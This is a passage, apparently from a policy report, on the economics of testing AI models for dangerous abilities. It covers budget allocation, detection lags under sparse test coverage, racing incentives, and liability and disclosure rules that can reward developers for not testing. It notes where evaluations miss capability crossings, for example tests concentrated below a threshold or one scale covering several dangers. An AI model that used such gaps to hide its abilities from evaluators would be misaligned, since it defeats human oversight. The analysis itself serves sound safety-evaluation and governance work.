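| At least 1,000 runs on each risk | 5.6 | 23.6 |
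| Equal shares | 15.0 | 21.6 |

The minimum adds 1.4 units of harm if the stated weight is right and prevents about 29.6 if the weight is really 50, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such an error is more than about 4.6 percent. Equal shares do slightly better than the minimum in the bad case but much worse in the expected one.

A minimum protects planners when they are too sure of the weights they set. It would be unnecessary if the weights fully reflected their uncertainty. For example, if the third risk has a 95 percent chance of weighing 1 and a 5 percent chance of weighing 50, its average weight is 3.45, and the ordinary rule would give it about 520 runs. But planners often have little evidence about a neglected risk, and they can't put a sensible probability on a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

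The minimum number of runs for each risk has to be large enough to give a reasonable chance of finding a fault. In the example, 1,000 runs have a 63 percent chance of exposing an existing fault, while 50 runs have a 5 percent chance and would mostly let the team report that it had tested for the risk. A team should therefore choose a minimum chance of detection and calculate the number of runs from that. A large minimum won't fit the budget if there are many risks. Testing 20 minor risks with 1,000 runs each would take 20,000 runs, more than three times the whole budget, so the team would have to combine some of the risks in one test or accept a lower chance of detection.

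### Testing at several levels of danger

The discussion so far has treated each fault as either present or absent, but many dangerous abilities come in degrees. A model may be able to break into a badly protected website but not a bank's systems. A team therefore has to decide which levels of hacking ability to test for, as well as how much to spend on testing for hacking overall.

Bova and colleagues designed their model mainly for this problem. It ranks all tests on a single scale of danger, and the tests' sensitivity, *r*(*u*), can vary with the level *u*. A test for a level beyond the system's true ability always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate of the system's danger, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects.

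If the system's true level is *y*, the chance that the estimate comes out at some level *x* or lower is

*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

The estimate can be that low only if every test between *x* and *y* missed. If we divide that stretch of the scale into small steps of width *h*, the tests in each step all miss with probability about 1 − *rh*. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exponential formula, just as multiplying the chances of many clean runs gave e^(−*pn*).

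Under these assumptions, the estimate can't be too high, but it will usually be too low. If the sensitivity has the same value *k* at every level, the average underestimate is (1 − e^(−*ky*))/*k*, which approaches 1/*k* as systems become more dangerous. The estimate would eventually be half a level too low on average for a programme with *k* = 2, and two levels too low for one with *k* = 0.5.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. Danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one level per period, and becomes unacceptable at a threshold of 5. They calculate the chance that a programme never notices the crossing before danger reaches 10, and the average delay when it does notice. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

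| Case | Stronger programme | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | Almost never misses; delay 0.5 | Misses just under 10%; delay 1.5 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Misses about 10%; delay just under 0.5 | Misses about 40%; delay 1.27 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, and the threshold lies beyond that point | Misses over 80%; delay about 1 | Misses over 80%; delay about 1 |

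In the first case, even the weaker programme does fairly well, because a system that slips past one test soon faces another. In the second case, the weaker programme no longer does fairly well, because there is only one level of reasonable testing after the threshold and very little beyond it. The stronger programme usually catches the system within that level. In the third case, the stronger programme loses its advantage, because all its good tests are for dangers below the threshold.

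Average delays can mislead on their own. When there is less testing, the weaker programme's average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 because many of the crossings that would have taken longest to notice are now missed and so drop out of the average. Reports of how quickly a programme detects danger should also include how often it fails to detect it.

Bova and colleagues also try the opposite arrangement, with few tests below level 6 and many above it. This programme has a good chance of eventually detecting that a system has crossed the threshold of 5, but it gives almost no warning. If the tests have a sensitivity of 0.1 at the lower levels, a system that has just reached the threshold would get an average rating of about 1.1, and people relying on that rating would think they had plenty of time.

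### Today's abilities and tomorrow's

Evaluators don't know exactly how dangerous the next system will be. If they did, they could put all their effort into tests at and just below that level. Bova and colleagues find that, without that knowledge, concentrating on one goal works badly whichever goal evaluators choose.

A team might test only for levels of danger near its current estimate. That estimate is probably already too low, so the team aims its next tests too low, misses more, and ends up with an estimate even further behind. If the relationship between general ability and danger suddenly changes, the team will also be slow to notice, because it has been extrapolating from its own past results.

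A team that tests only around a distant threshold gets negative results until the threshold is close, so it can't see the trend, and its funders may take those results as a reason to spend less. It also gets no warning of harm below the threshold, which matters if the threshold is too high or if several moderate abilities are dangerous in combination.

Bova and colleagues therefore recommend that each period's budget include both tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They add that a team that starts late has to build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend. They expect competition between developers to shorten that time further. They do not specify the balance, and the right one would depend on how fast abilities are growing and how far away the threshold is.

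Their formula helps decide where to put the more severe tests. The chance of detecting a crossing depends on the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. A test just above the threshold can catch every system that has passed that point, whereas a test four levels higher can catch only systems that have got that far. If the two cost the same and are equally sensitive, the lower one is better for detecting a crossing. The higher one is useful for measuring how far past the threshold a system has gone.

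### When a small budget drops the hardest tasks

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) adds prices, which the first model lacks, using data from METR on how AI systems perform on tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and a system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Bova projected the time horizon at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, assuming that it doubles about every seven months.

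He also estimated that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. The longest tasks therefore use most of the budget. If six tasks last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, with costs in proportion, dropping the longest saves 51 percent of the money, while dropping the three shortest saves 11 percent.

A full evaluation in Bova's simulation ranges from tasks the system solves 90 percent of the time to tasks it solves 10 percent of the time. When the budget is too small for this, the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Bova assumed this behaviour rather than observing it in evaluators. A real team could instead keep the hardest tasks and make fewer attempts at each level of difficulty, which he did not simulate.

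He then compared two ways of measuring danger from the results. The first, which he treats as business as usual, adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight. The second is METR's method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which success falls to 50 percent. Both used a threshold of a 2²⁰-second time horizon, or about 290 hours.

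The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With a smaller budget, it detected the crossing late and was more likely to miss it throughout the period. A system can't earn points on tasks that the evaluators have removed, so its score stays low even as its ability grows. The fitted curve had no such delay, even after large cuts, because the results on easier tasks show where the curve is heading.

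This is a good reason to record the difficulty of every task and report more than a total score. But the simulation favours the fitted curve, because Bova generated the systems' successes and failures from a curve of the same shape. He also gave every future system the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data varied a lot. A real system that does well on tasks of up to a day might fail at longer ones for some new reason, or succeed at them unexpectedly, and a curve fitted only to the shorter tasks would not predict either.

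Time horizons have also grown faster than the simulation's assumed doubling time of seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks. To check for a 290-hour horizon, an evaluator would have to extrapolate far beyond that limit or build many expensive new tasks.

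### Whether danger fits on one scale

Both papers report simulations, and neither has been checked against a record of real evaluations that caught or missed a dangerous ability. Bova and colleagues call their numbers purely illustrative and say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered applying their model to published tests by Apollo Research and METR, but found it hard to work out the tests' implied sensitivity.

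The most important assumption for dividing a budget is that danger lies on a single scale. Bova and colleagues offer tentative support for this, as evaluators expect more severe abilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve. This is plausible within one subject, since an agent that can break into a well-defended network can probably break into a weak one.

The assumption of a single scale is much less plausible across subjects than within one, because a test for advanced hacking can't detect advanced virology. Suppose a team's tests have a combined sensitivity of 2 per level. On a single scale, the chance of detecting a system one level past the threshold would be 86 percent. If half the tests are for hacking and half are for biology, only a sensitivity of 1 applies to a system that is dangerous only in biology, and the chance of detecting it falls to 63 percent. If the team spreads the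 same effort evenly over ten separate dangers, the chance of detecting a system with only one of them is 18 percent. Treating separate dangers as one scale would therefore greatly overstate the programme's reliability.

Within a subject, too, harder tasks aren't always more harmful. A person may need weeks to prove a theorem that endangers nobody, but can harm a company in a moment by deleting its records. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury avoid this problem by scoring the consequences of a failure separately from how often it happens. Bova's second paper can't avoid it, because it measures both difficulty and danger by how long a task takes a person.

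A team can deal with much of this by giving each danger its own scale. It would first divide the budget among hacking, biology and other dangers, with a minimum for each, and then divide each share among levels. Bova lists scores with several dimensions as a next step for his work. Separate scales would still miss some dangerous combinations of abilities. Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from systems that combine abilities such as long-term planning, deception and collusion with other systems. A system could be below the threshold on each and still be dangerous, so a team worried about a particular combination needs a test that requires all those abilities at once.

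## Why testing is worth less to a developer than to society

In the worked example, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes harm of 1,000, counting everyone's losses. A developer will rarely bear all of that. Suppose it bears 20 percent, through lawsuits, lost business and damage to its own systems, and others bear the rest. Releasing the model without safeguards then costs the developer 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average, but safeguards cost 60, so it would release the model without testing it or adding safeguards.

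The test would change that choice. A flagged model has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would cost the developer 94, and it would pay for safeguards instead. Its expected cost with the test is

0.17 × 60 + 0.02 × 200 = 14.2,

which makes the test worth 20 − 14.2 = 5.8 to the developer. For society, the expected cost falls from 100 to 30.2, a saving of 69.8. If the test costs 10, the developer will skip it, although it would save society seven times its price.

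Other shares of the harm give different results:

| Developer's share of the harm | Its choice without a test | Value of the test to the developer | Saving to society if the developer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release unprotected | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Release unprotected | 5.8 | 69.8 |
| 40% | Release unprotected | 21.8 | 69.8 |
| 80% | Add safeguards | 33.8 | 29.8 |
| 100% | Add safeguards | 29.8 | 29.8 |

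A developer tests too little when it bears only a small share of the harm its models could cause. If that share is below about 13 percent, the developer would release even a flagged model, so the test is worth nothing to it. Paying for the test on its behalf would not help unless someone also made it act on the result. At a share of 80 percent, the developer slightly overvalues the test, because a result that clears the model saves it the full cost of safeguards, while others bear part of the harm from dangerous models that the test missed.

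### Harm that falls on others

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not bear. The developer's share also shrinks for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth 100 bears at most 10 percent of a harm of 1,000, and at most 1 percent of a harm of 10,000.

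A low share affects what kind of test a developer wants, as well as whether it tests. In the example, each extra percentage point of dangerous models caught saves society 0.94 but is worth only 0.14 to a developer with a 20 percent share. Each extra point of false alarms costs each of them 0.54. The developer therefore cares much more about avoiding false alarms than about catching dangerous models. It would slightly prefer a test that catches only 50 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags just 2 percent of safe ones to the one in the example. That test is worth 5.9 to the developer, but it would save society 45.9 instead of 69.8.

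The share of harm that a developer bears can also differ between risks, which distorts how it divides a fixed testing budget. Suppose two risks are equally serious for society, each with a weight of 100, and each test run has a 0.001 chance of exposing the fault. The developer bears half the harm from one, perhaps bad answers to paying customers, and a twentieth of the harm from the other, perhaps attacks on strangers. With 6,000 runs, it would do best for itself by using 4,151 on the first and 1,849 on the second. That would leave society with 17.3 units of expected harm, compared with 10.0 under an equal split. An outsider who looked only at the size of the testing budget would miss this distortion.

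### Methods that rivals can use for free

Even a developer that bore all the harm from its own model would have too little reason to invent new tests, because rivals can copy a published test without paying for it. Suppose a new test method would be worth 5.8 to each of four developers and costs 15 to create. Together they would gain 23.2, but none of them would pay 15 alone. If the method costs only 4, each developer might create its own version and keep it secret, so the four would spend 16 in total to develop the same method.

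Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a more general version in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, modelling many companies that use AI agents and choose how much effort to spend verifying the agents' work. The model has three main assumptions. Each extra unit of effort costs a company more than the last. Everyone's effort adds to a common pool, through shared tools, precedents and safety knowledge, and a larger pool lets people check a larger share of AI work. Each company counts only a fraction *θ* of the harm that unchecked work does to society.

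Let *v* be one company's effort, *κ*′(*v*) the cost of its next unit, and *M* the harm that one more unit in the pool would prevent. *M* is larger when companies deploy more AI work and when that work departs further from what people intended. Each company stops when

*κ*′(*v*) = *θM*.

A planner who counted all the harm would set *θ* to 1. Because *κ*′ rises with effort, companies with any smaller *θ* stop testing too early. For example, if *κ*′(*v*) = *v* and *M* is constant, companies with a *θ* of 0.2 supply a fifth of the effort the planner would choose.

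The equation is, if anything, too optimistic. Catalini and colleagues assume infinitely many companies, so no single company can change the pool, and a purely selfish one would contribute nothing. They also combine harm to outsiders and benefits to rivals in *θ*. These two problems need different remedies, since making a company pay for the harm it causes would not reward it for helping its competitors. They describe this part of their work as a sketch and say a full treatment will follow.

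In their policy advice, Catalini and colleagues apply the argument to evaluation suites and records of rare failures. Companies tend to keep such records private as a competitive advantage, so one company can repeat an error that another has already found. They want governments to fund shared datasets and testing software, and to subsidise independent testers who publish what they find.

### Races in which delay costs the lead

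Testing that delays a release may also let a rival get ahead. The best-known model of this problem comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety. The highest-scoring company wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

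If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other company gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Now suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its closest rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival holds back only if

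*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, it chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. It could double its safety level to 0.4 if the companies minded losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), or if its lead were 0.4.

Later work also finds that close races are dangerous. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reports less safety when competitors are evenly matched than when one has an overwhelming advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that companies could cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile, even counting the winner's better reputation and stronger hold on customers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay more and move more slowly, so cutting corners can be tempting even though only the unsafe developers bear the risk.

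*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. People playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. But they were individuals playing a game, while a company has to answer to lawyers, customers and a board.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety an extra month must bring before a racing company will accept the delay. For *N* companies, the minimum reduction in total catastrophe risk, roughly measured, is

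*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the loss from each month of waiting, *κ* (unrelated to the *κ*′ above) is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. With three companies and Gan's numbers, a company acting alone would accept a month's delay only if testing cut the risk by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, 0.25 points would be enough, because no company would fall behind a rival. A month of testing that cut the risk by 3 points would be well worth it to the three companies together, but none of them would do it alone.

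Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the contest for the prize and 0.5 from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. That split largely reflects Gan's inputs, since he set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. His model also lets companies choose how fast to develop but not how much safety work to do. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

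Competing firms can still have reason to be cautious. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leader pauses out of self-interest to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

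In contrast, the firms in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keep racing no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because one firm's caution does not lower the total risk. If a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, a firm that waits faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses does reduce the danger, at least until its rival catches up.

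Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Evaluating models still in internal use could make restraint easier if rivals learned the results, but the developer paying for the evaluations has little reason to count this further benefit.

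### A developer with a safety budget

People inside a company may find it more natural to talk about how much delay or expense the company will tolerate than about its share of the harm. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Anyone who wants more safety can either make safety measures less of a drain on usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more of it.

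According to Redwood Research, this picture fits two situations. In one, the developer is reasonable but rushed. It cares about the same risks as its critics but might fear that a less careful competitor a year behind will catch up. In the other, the developer cares less about those risks but will make concessions up to some limit, for instance because valued employees might quit. Those employees can ask for the measures they think reduce risk most relative to the burden on the company, and because they work there, they can check whether the company carries them out.

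This account does not hold when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or aims. A developer that wants to satisfy uninformed staff, a regulator or the public will choose whatever satisfies them with the least effort. Outside assessors can cause the same problem if they have to focus on points they can justify to an important audience.

Suppose a developer will accept ten days of delay. It could run either two obscure five-day tests, which would remove 20 and 12 units of expected harm, or one famous ten-day test, which would remove 15. It would run the two obscure tests and remove 32 units if it wanted to reduce risk, but it would run the famous one if it wanted to quiet its critics. If it then agreed to another ten days for the same reason, it might use them for the next most famous test.

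The value of a larger safety budget therefore depends on the judgement of those who influence how the developer spends it. Redwood Research suggests that they ask for particular measures, chosen partly for how easily outsiders can understand and check them. It also favours techniques that work even when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. This is sensible advice for outsiders with little influence, but it could steer them away from valuable tests that are hard to explain.

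### Forces that favour more testing

Reputation can make up for some of the harm that a developer would otherwise ignore. In the worked example, the test is worth nothing to a developer that bears 10 percent of the harm. If an accident would also drive away business worth 100, the developer would stand to lose as much as if it bore 20 percent of the harm, and the test would be worth 5.8 to it.

Customers can add to this pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of such accidents, so a safer chatbot lowers their costs and helps them take sales from rivals. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.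 The supplier, which corresponds to a large AI developer, may still invest too little because its fees capture only part of what a safer model is worth to the businesses.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which reputation and customer demand are both weaker incentives to test. Customers notice frequent errors and can take their business elsewhere, but they have no record by which to judge a danger that has never materialised. They may also find it hard to tell a good test from a bad one. A customer who asks only whether the developer tested for biological weapons gives it a reason to run some test, but no reason to make that test accurate. When one company's accident damages trust in the whole industry, the others lose business however well they tested.

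Staff are better placed than customers to judge how good a test is. They have the most influence when the company would struggle to replace them, and that influence depends on which risks they happen to care about.

An insurer could have a similar effect by charging less for well-tested models, which would make the developer pay for part of the expected harm in advance. If the premium ignored testing, the developer would have less reason to test, since the insurer would pay for accidents and the developer would save nothing by preventing them. Catalini and colleagues argue that insurers cannot price these risks without standard incident reports and records they can audit. They also think private insurers may be unable to cover the widest effects of very advanced systems.

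Developers need the least outside pressure to do testing that improves their product. The interview agent's reviews, for example, may pay for themselves by reducing support requests. If the test in the worked example also revealed faults, and fixing them was worth 10 in extra sales, the test's value to a developer with a 20 percent share would rise from 5.8 to 15.8. But this incentive favours tests of reliability and everyday usefulness, since few customers would pay more for a model because its developer had measured how well it could help someone make a virus.

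These forces are all strongest for frequent, visible failures that affect paying customers, so the case for outside funding or rules is strongest for rare dangers to people who are not customers.

### Whether outside testing adds or replaces

If a government institute starts testing models at its own expense, developers may do less testing themselves. Suppose we add to the model of Catalini and colleagues the assumption that each extra hour of testing, whoever does it, prevents less harm than the one before. An hour of outside testing then replaces some of the developers' own testing, but always less than an hour. The smaller *θ* is, the less it replaces, because developers that ignore most of the harm were doing little testing to begin with. Outsiders therefore add most by testing for dangers that developers have little reason to examine.

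Developers may also respond to better safety by moving faster. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* discusses why a breakthrough that made safety cheaper might leave deployed systems just as risky. Gan's simulations suggest part of the reason. When he made safety research more productive, racing companies sped up, which offset 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Gan also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

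Even when the developer keeps its own test, a second one can make things worse. Suppose an institute offers the developer with a 20 percent share a free test, as accurate as its own, that makes its errors independently. The developer then has to decide what to do when the tests disagree. Leaving out the price of the tests, the expected costs are:

| Tests and rule for adding safeguards | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
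|---|---|---|
| One test, by either party | 14.2 | 30.2 |
| Both tests, safeguards only if both flag the model | 11.6 | 40.4 |
| Both tests, safeguards if either flags the model | 16.8 | 20.0 |

If left to choose, the developer would add safeguards only when both tests flagged the model, using a pass on the second test to ignore a flag from the first. Society's cost would then be higher than with one test. The developer gains only 2.6 from keeping its own test, so it would drop the test if running it cost 4, and the institute's test would replace the developer's instead of adding to it. Society gets the full benefit of the second test only if the developer keeps running its own and has to act on a flag from either one.

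## How liability and disclosure rules can reward not testing

In the worked example, a test is worth 5.8 to a developer that bears 20 percent of the harm. Now suppose that a positive result costs the developer another 40, whatever the developer does next. The 40 could come from a duty to report the result, a delay to the release, or damages in a later lawsuit where the result is evidence against the company. The test flags 17 percent of models, so the developer's expected cost with the test rises by 0.17 × 40 = 6.8, from 14.2 to 21.0. Releasing the model untested costs the developer 20, so the test is now worth −1.0.

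This developer would refuse the test even if it were free. Choosing not to learn something because knowing it would leave one worse off is called strategic ignorance. In ordinary under-testing, a developer thinks a test isn't worth its price but would accept the result for free. The test would still save society 63 if the whole 40 were a real cost, such as lost working time, and 69.8 if the 40 only moved money from the developer to someone else.

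Testing can make the developer worse off here because other people treat the developer differently once it has the result. Information normally can't make a decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore it. If the charge is above about 34, the developer prefers not to test. But if the charge applied only when the developer released a flagged model without safeguards, the developer would add the safeguards, pay no charge, and value the test at 5.8 again.

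Existing rules often impose duties that depend on what a company knows. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites an American rule that companies studying a new drug must report any finding from animal tests that suggests a significant risk to people. It also cites lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which one issue was whether the company had disclosed what it knew.

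### What the law expects a developer to have known

The classic analysis of this problem is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In his model, someone who might cause harm can find out how severe it would be before deciding how careful to be. They care only about their average costs and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise and extend his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and Shavell found that this leads it to acquire the right amount of information. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, and the result depends on whether courts expect it to have informed itself.

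We can see the difference by changing the worked example slightly. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and safeguards that cost 60 prevent 90 percent of the harm of 1,000. A perfect test is available, and a developer that is liable has to pay in full. Without the test, the best choice for society is to release the model unprotected, at an expected cost of 20. With the test, only dangerous models get safeguards, and the cost is 0.02 × (60 + 100) = 3.2. The test is therefore worth 16.8 to society. Its value to the developer depends on the rule:

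| Liability rule | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Negligence, with a duty to find out | 20 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Negligence, judged only on what the developer knew | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

Under the last rule, a developer that doesn't test its models has done nothing wrong, because a 2 percent chance of danger doesn't justify safeguards that cost 60. If it tests, it has to buy them for every model it finds to be dangerous. This costs an average of 1.2 per model, which the developer can avoid by not testing.

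The same rule encourages testing when danger is more likely. If the chance were 10 percent, even a developer without the test would have to add safeguards to every model to avoid being negligent, at a cost of 60 each. A developer with the test would add them to only one model in ten, at an average cost of 6, so the test would be worth 54. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, in general, the rule discourages learning about a danger when informed companies would have to spend more on care, on average, than uninformed ones. This discouragement is a particular problem for unlikely dangers, which include many of the worst ones that AI developers test for.

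A duty to find out can cause too much testing. In the middle row of the table, a developer that tests and then adds safeguards has met its duty, so it doesn't pay for the remaining tenth of the harm. The test is worth 2 more to the developer than to society, and the developer would buy it at a price of 18. In another paper from 1992, Louis Kaplow and Shavell made this argument about negligence in general.

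All of this assumes that courts make no mistakes and that the developer can pay. Even strict liability gives a developer little reason to test if the harm would far exceed what the company is worth.

### When silence could mean ignorance

Developers may also avoid testing because they would have to publish the result. An older line of theory suggests that no rule is needed to make them publish. Daughety and Reinganum (2010) explain in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* that if buyers know that every company knows how safe its product is, and companies can prove their products' safety at no cost, the safest company will do so. The next safest will then do the same to avoid being grouped with worse products, and so on, until buyers assume that a company that stays silent has the least safe product.

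This no longer holds when a company might not know its product's quality. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied the choice to test in a 1985 model where tests are free. Without a disclosure rule, buyers can reasonably assume that every company has tested, so they suspect a silent company of hiding a bad result. If a rule forces companies to publish any result they have, buyers can infer that a law-abiding company that publishes nothing has not tested. A company that fears a bad result more than it hopes for a good one can then skip the test without arousing that suspicion.

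Polinsky and Shavell add a cost of testing that differs between companies. Each company sells a different product to buyers, who bear the harm themselves and pay less if they expect more of it. In an example with invented numbers, a product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to cause a harm of 0 or 6 per unit. If buyers expect a harm of *h* per unit, a company must charge 10 − *h* − *q* to sell *q* units, so its highest possible profit is (10 − *h*)²/4.

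| Company's position | Harm buyers expect | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, product safe, result published | 0 | 25 |
| Tested, product harmful, result published | 6 | 4 |
| Untested, where publication is compulsory | 3 | 12.25 |
| Silent, where publication is voluntary | 4 | 9 |

The last row assumes that half of all companies test. Of every four companies, two have not tested, one has tested and found harm, and one has tested and published good news. The three that published nothing have an average harm of (3 + 3 + 6)/3 = 4.

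If publication is compulsory, a company makes an average profit of 14.5 with testing and 12.25 without it, so the test is worth 2.25. If publication is voluntary, a company with a bad result can stay silent and make 9, which raises the average profit from testing to 17. An untested company also makes 9, so the test is worth 8. Voluntary disclosure therefore encourages testing both by letting companies hide bad results and by casting suspicion on untested ones. Any company whose test costs between 2.25 and 8 would stop testing if publication became compulsory.

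Either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers all the test results, but companies may run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell looked for a simple condition that would show which effect is larger and didn't find one. In their model, the test always has some value even when disclosure is compulsory, because a company can set a better price once it knows the harm. Compulsory disclosure alone therefore makes companies in the model test less, but doesn't make them refuse a free test. They would refuse one only if they faced some further penalty, such as the 40 in the worked example.

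The choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter under strict liability with full compensation. Buyers who know they will be repaid for any harm have no reason to care about test results, and companies test to forecast what they will owe. If buyers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, a strictly liable company may want to publish bad news so that buyers take precautions, but only if careless buyers are denied compensation.

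Polinsky and Shavell expect companies to test too little in most cases, because buyers get part of the benefit. With straight-line demand, as in the example above, information is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. But they also give an example in which a company would test too much. Nine-tenths of buyers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, while its harm is 4 with a probability of 0.8 and 6 otherwise. An uninformed company charges 0.6 and sells to everyone. An informed company charges 1 and sells to everyone when the harm is 4, but only to the buyers who value the product at 7 when the harm is 6. Its average profit is 0.82. The information is worth 0.22 to the company but only 0.18 to society, because part of the company's gain comes at buyers' expense.

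These models apply less well to AI risks that fall on people other than the customer. Lost sales are a weaker reason to avoid testing for those risks, and the main deterrents are delay, regulation and lawsuits.

### Insurance against being in the wrong group

A company without insurance has good reason to learn about its own risks, even if it is risk-averse. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can remove this reason. In their model, potential injurers are risk-averse, information is free, and insurers charge each customer a fair premium based on what it knows and how careful it is. Learning about its risks helps a company choose the right level of care, but it also reveals whether the company belongs in the low-premium or high-premium group.

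Suppose an untested company can get full cover for 20. If it tests first, its total costs for care and insurance are equally likely to be 5 or 33. The average is 19, so testing saves an average of 1 through better care. But a company that would pay more than 1 to avoid the gamble will stay untested and insured. Under strict liability, this choice is also right for society in the model, because the company bears all the costs and its dislike of risk counts too.

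Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a different insurance policy that can remove the financial risk of testing. It charges every company the same premium and gives a rebate to those that discover they are dangerous and pay for the extra care they need. A company is then no poorer after a bad result than after a good one, so it has no reason to avoid the test. The insurer has to be able to check that the company took the extra care.

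The effect is probably small for a large AI company with many investors, since it can absorb risks that would worry a small business. Insurance is a more immediate problem because it can shield decision-makers from the consequences of their decisions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research on lawsuits against outside company directors, which found only 13 cases in 25 years in which directors paid any of their own money.

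Insurers don't yet price most AI risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that existing policies cover most of the risk from AI agents by accident, without mentioning it. They want insurers to write explicit cover and use test scores to set prices. This would reward companies that score well, but it would also create the gamble that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe. An insurer could avoid that by requiring every customer to take the test, so that nobody could get cheaper cover by staying untested.

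### Untested chemicals and unpublished audits

Companies seldom admit to staying ignorant on purpose, so the evidence is indirect. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the American law professor Wendy Wagner argued that chemical manufacturers do this. People who sue over an illness have to show that the chemical could have caused it, which usually takes scientific studies. They will probably lose without any, so a manufacturer that does its own research may give them the evidence they need to win. American law also required companies to report evidence of substantial risks but gave them no general duty to look for it.

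In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for basic toxicity data on nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found no public data for 43 percent of them and a full set for only 7 percent. These gaps fit Wagner's account, but companies may also have not wanted to pay for tests, or have tested and not disclosed the results. Some had clearly withheld information about risks, because the EPA received more than 10,000 overdue risk reports in the 1990s when it capped fines for companies that submitted them.

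Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent audit every year for certain software used in hiring or promotion. The auditor compares how often the software favours applicants of different sexes and races, and the employer has to publish the results. The law sets no pass mark. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software.

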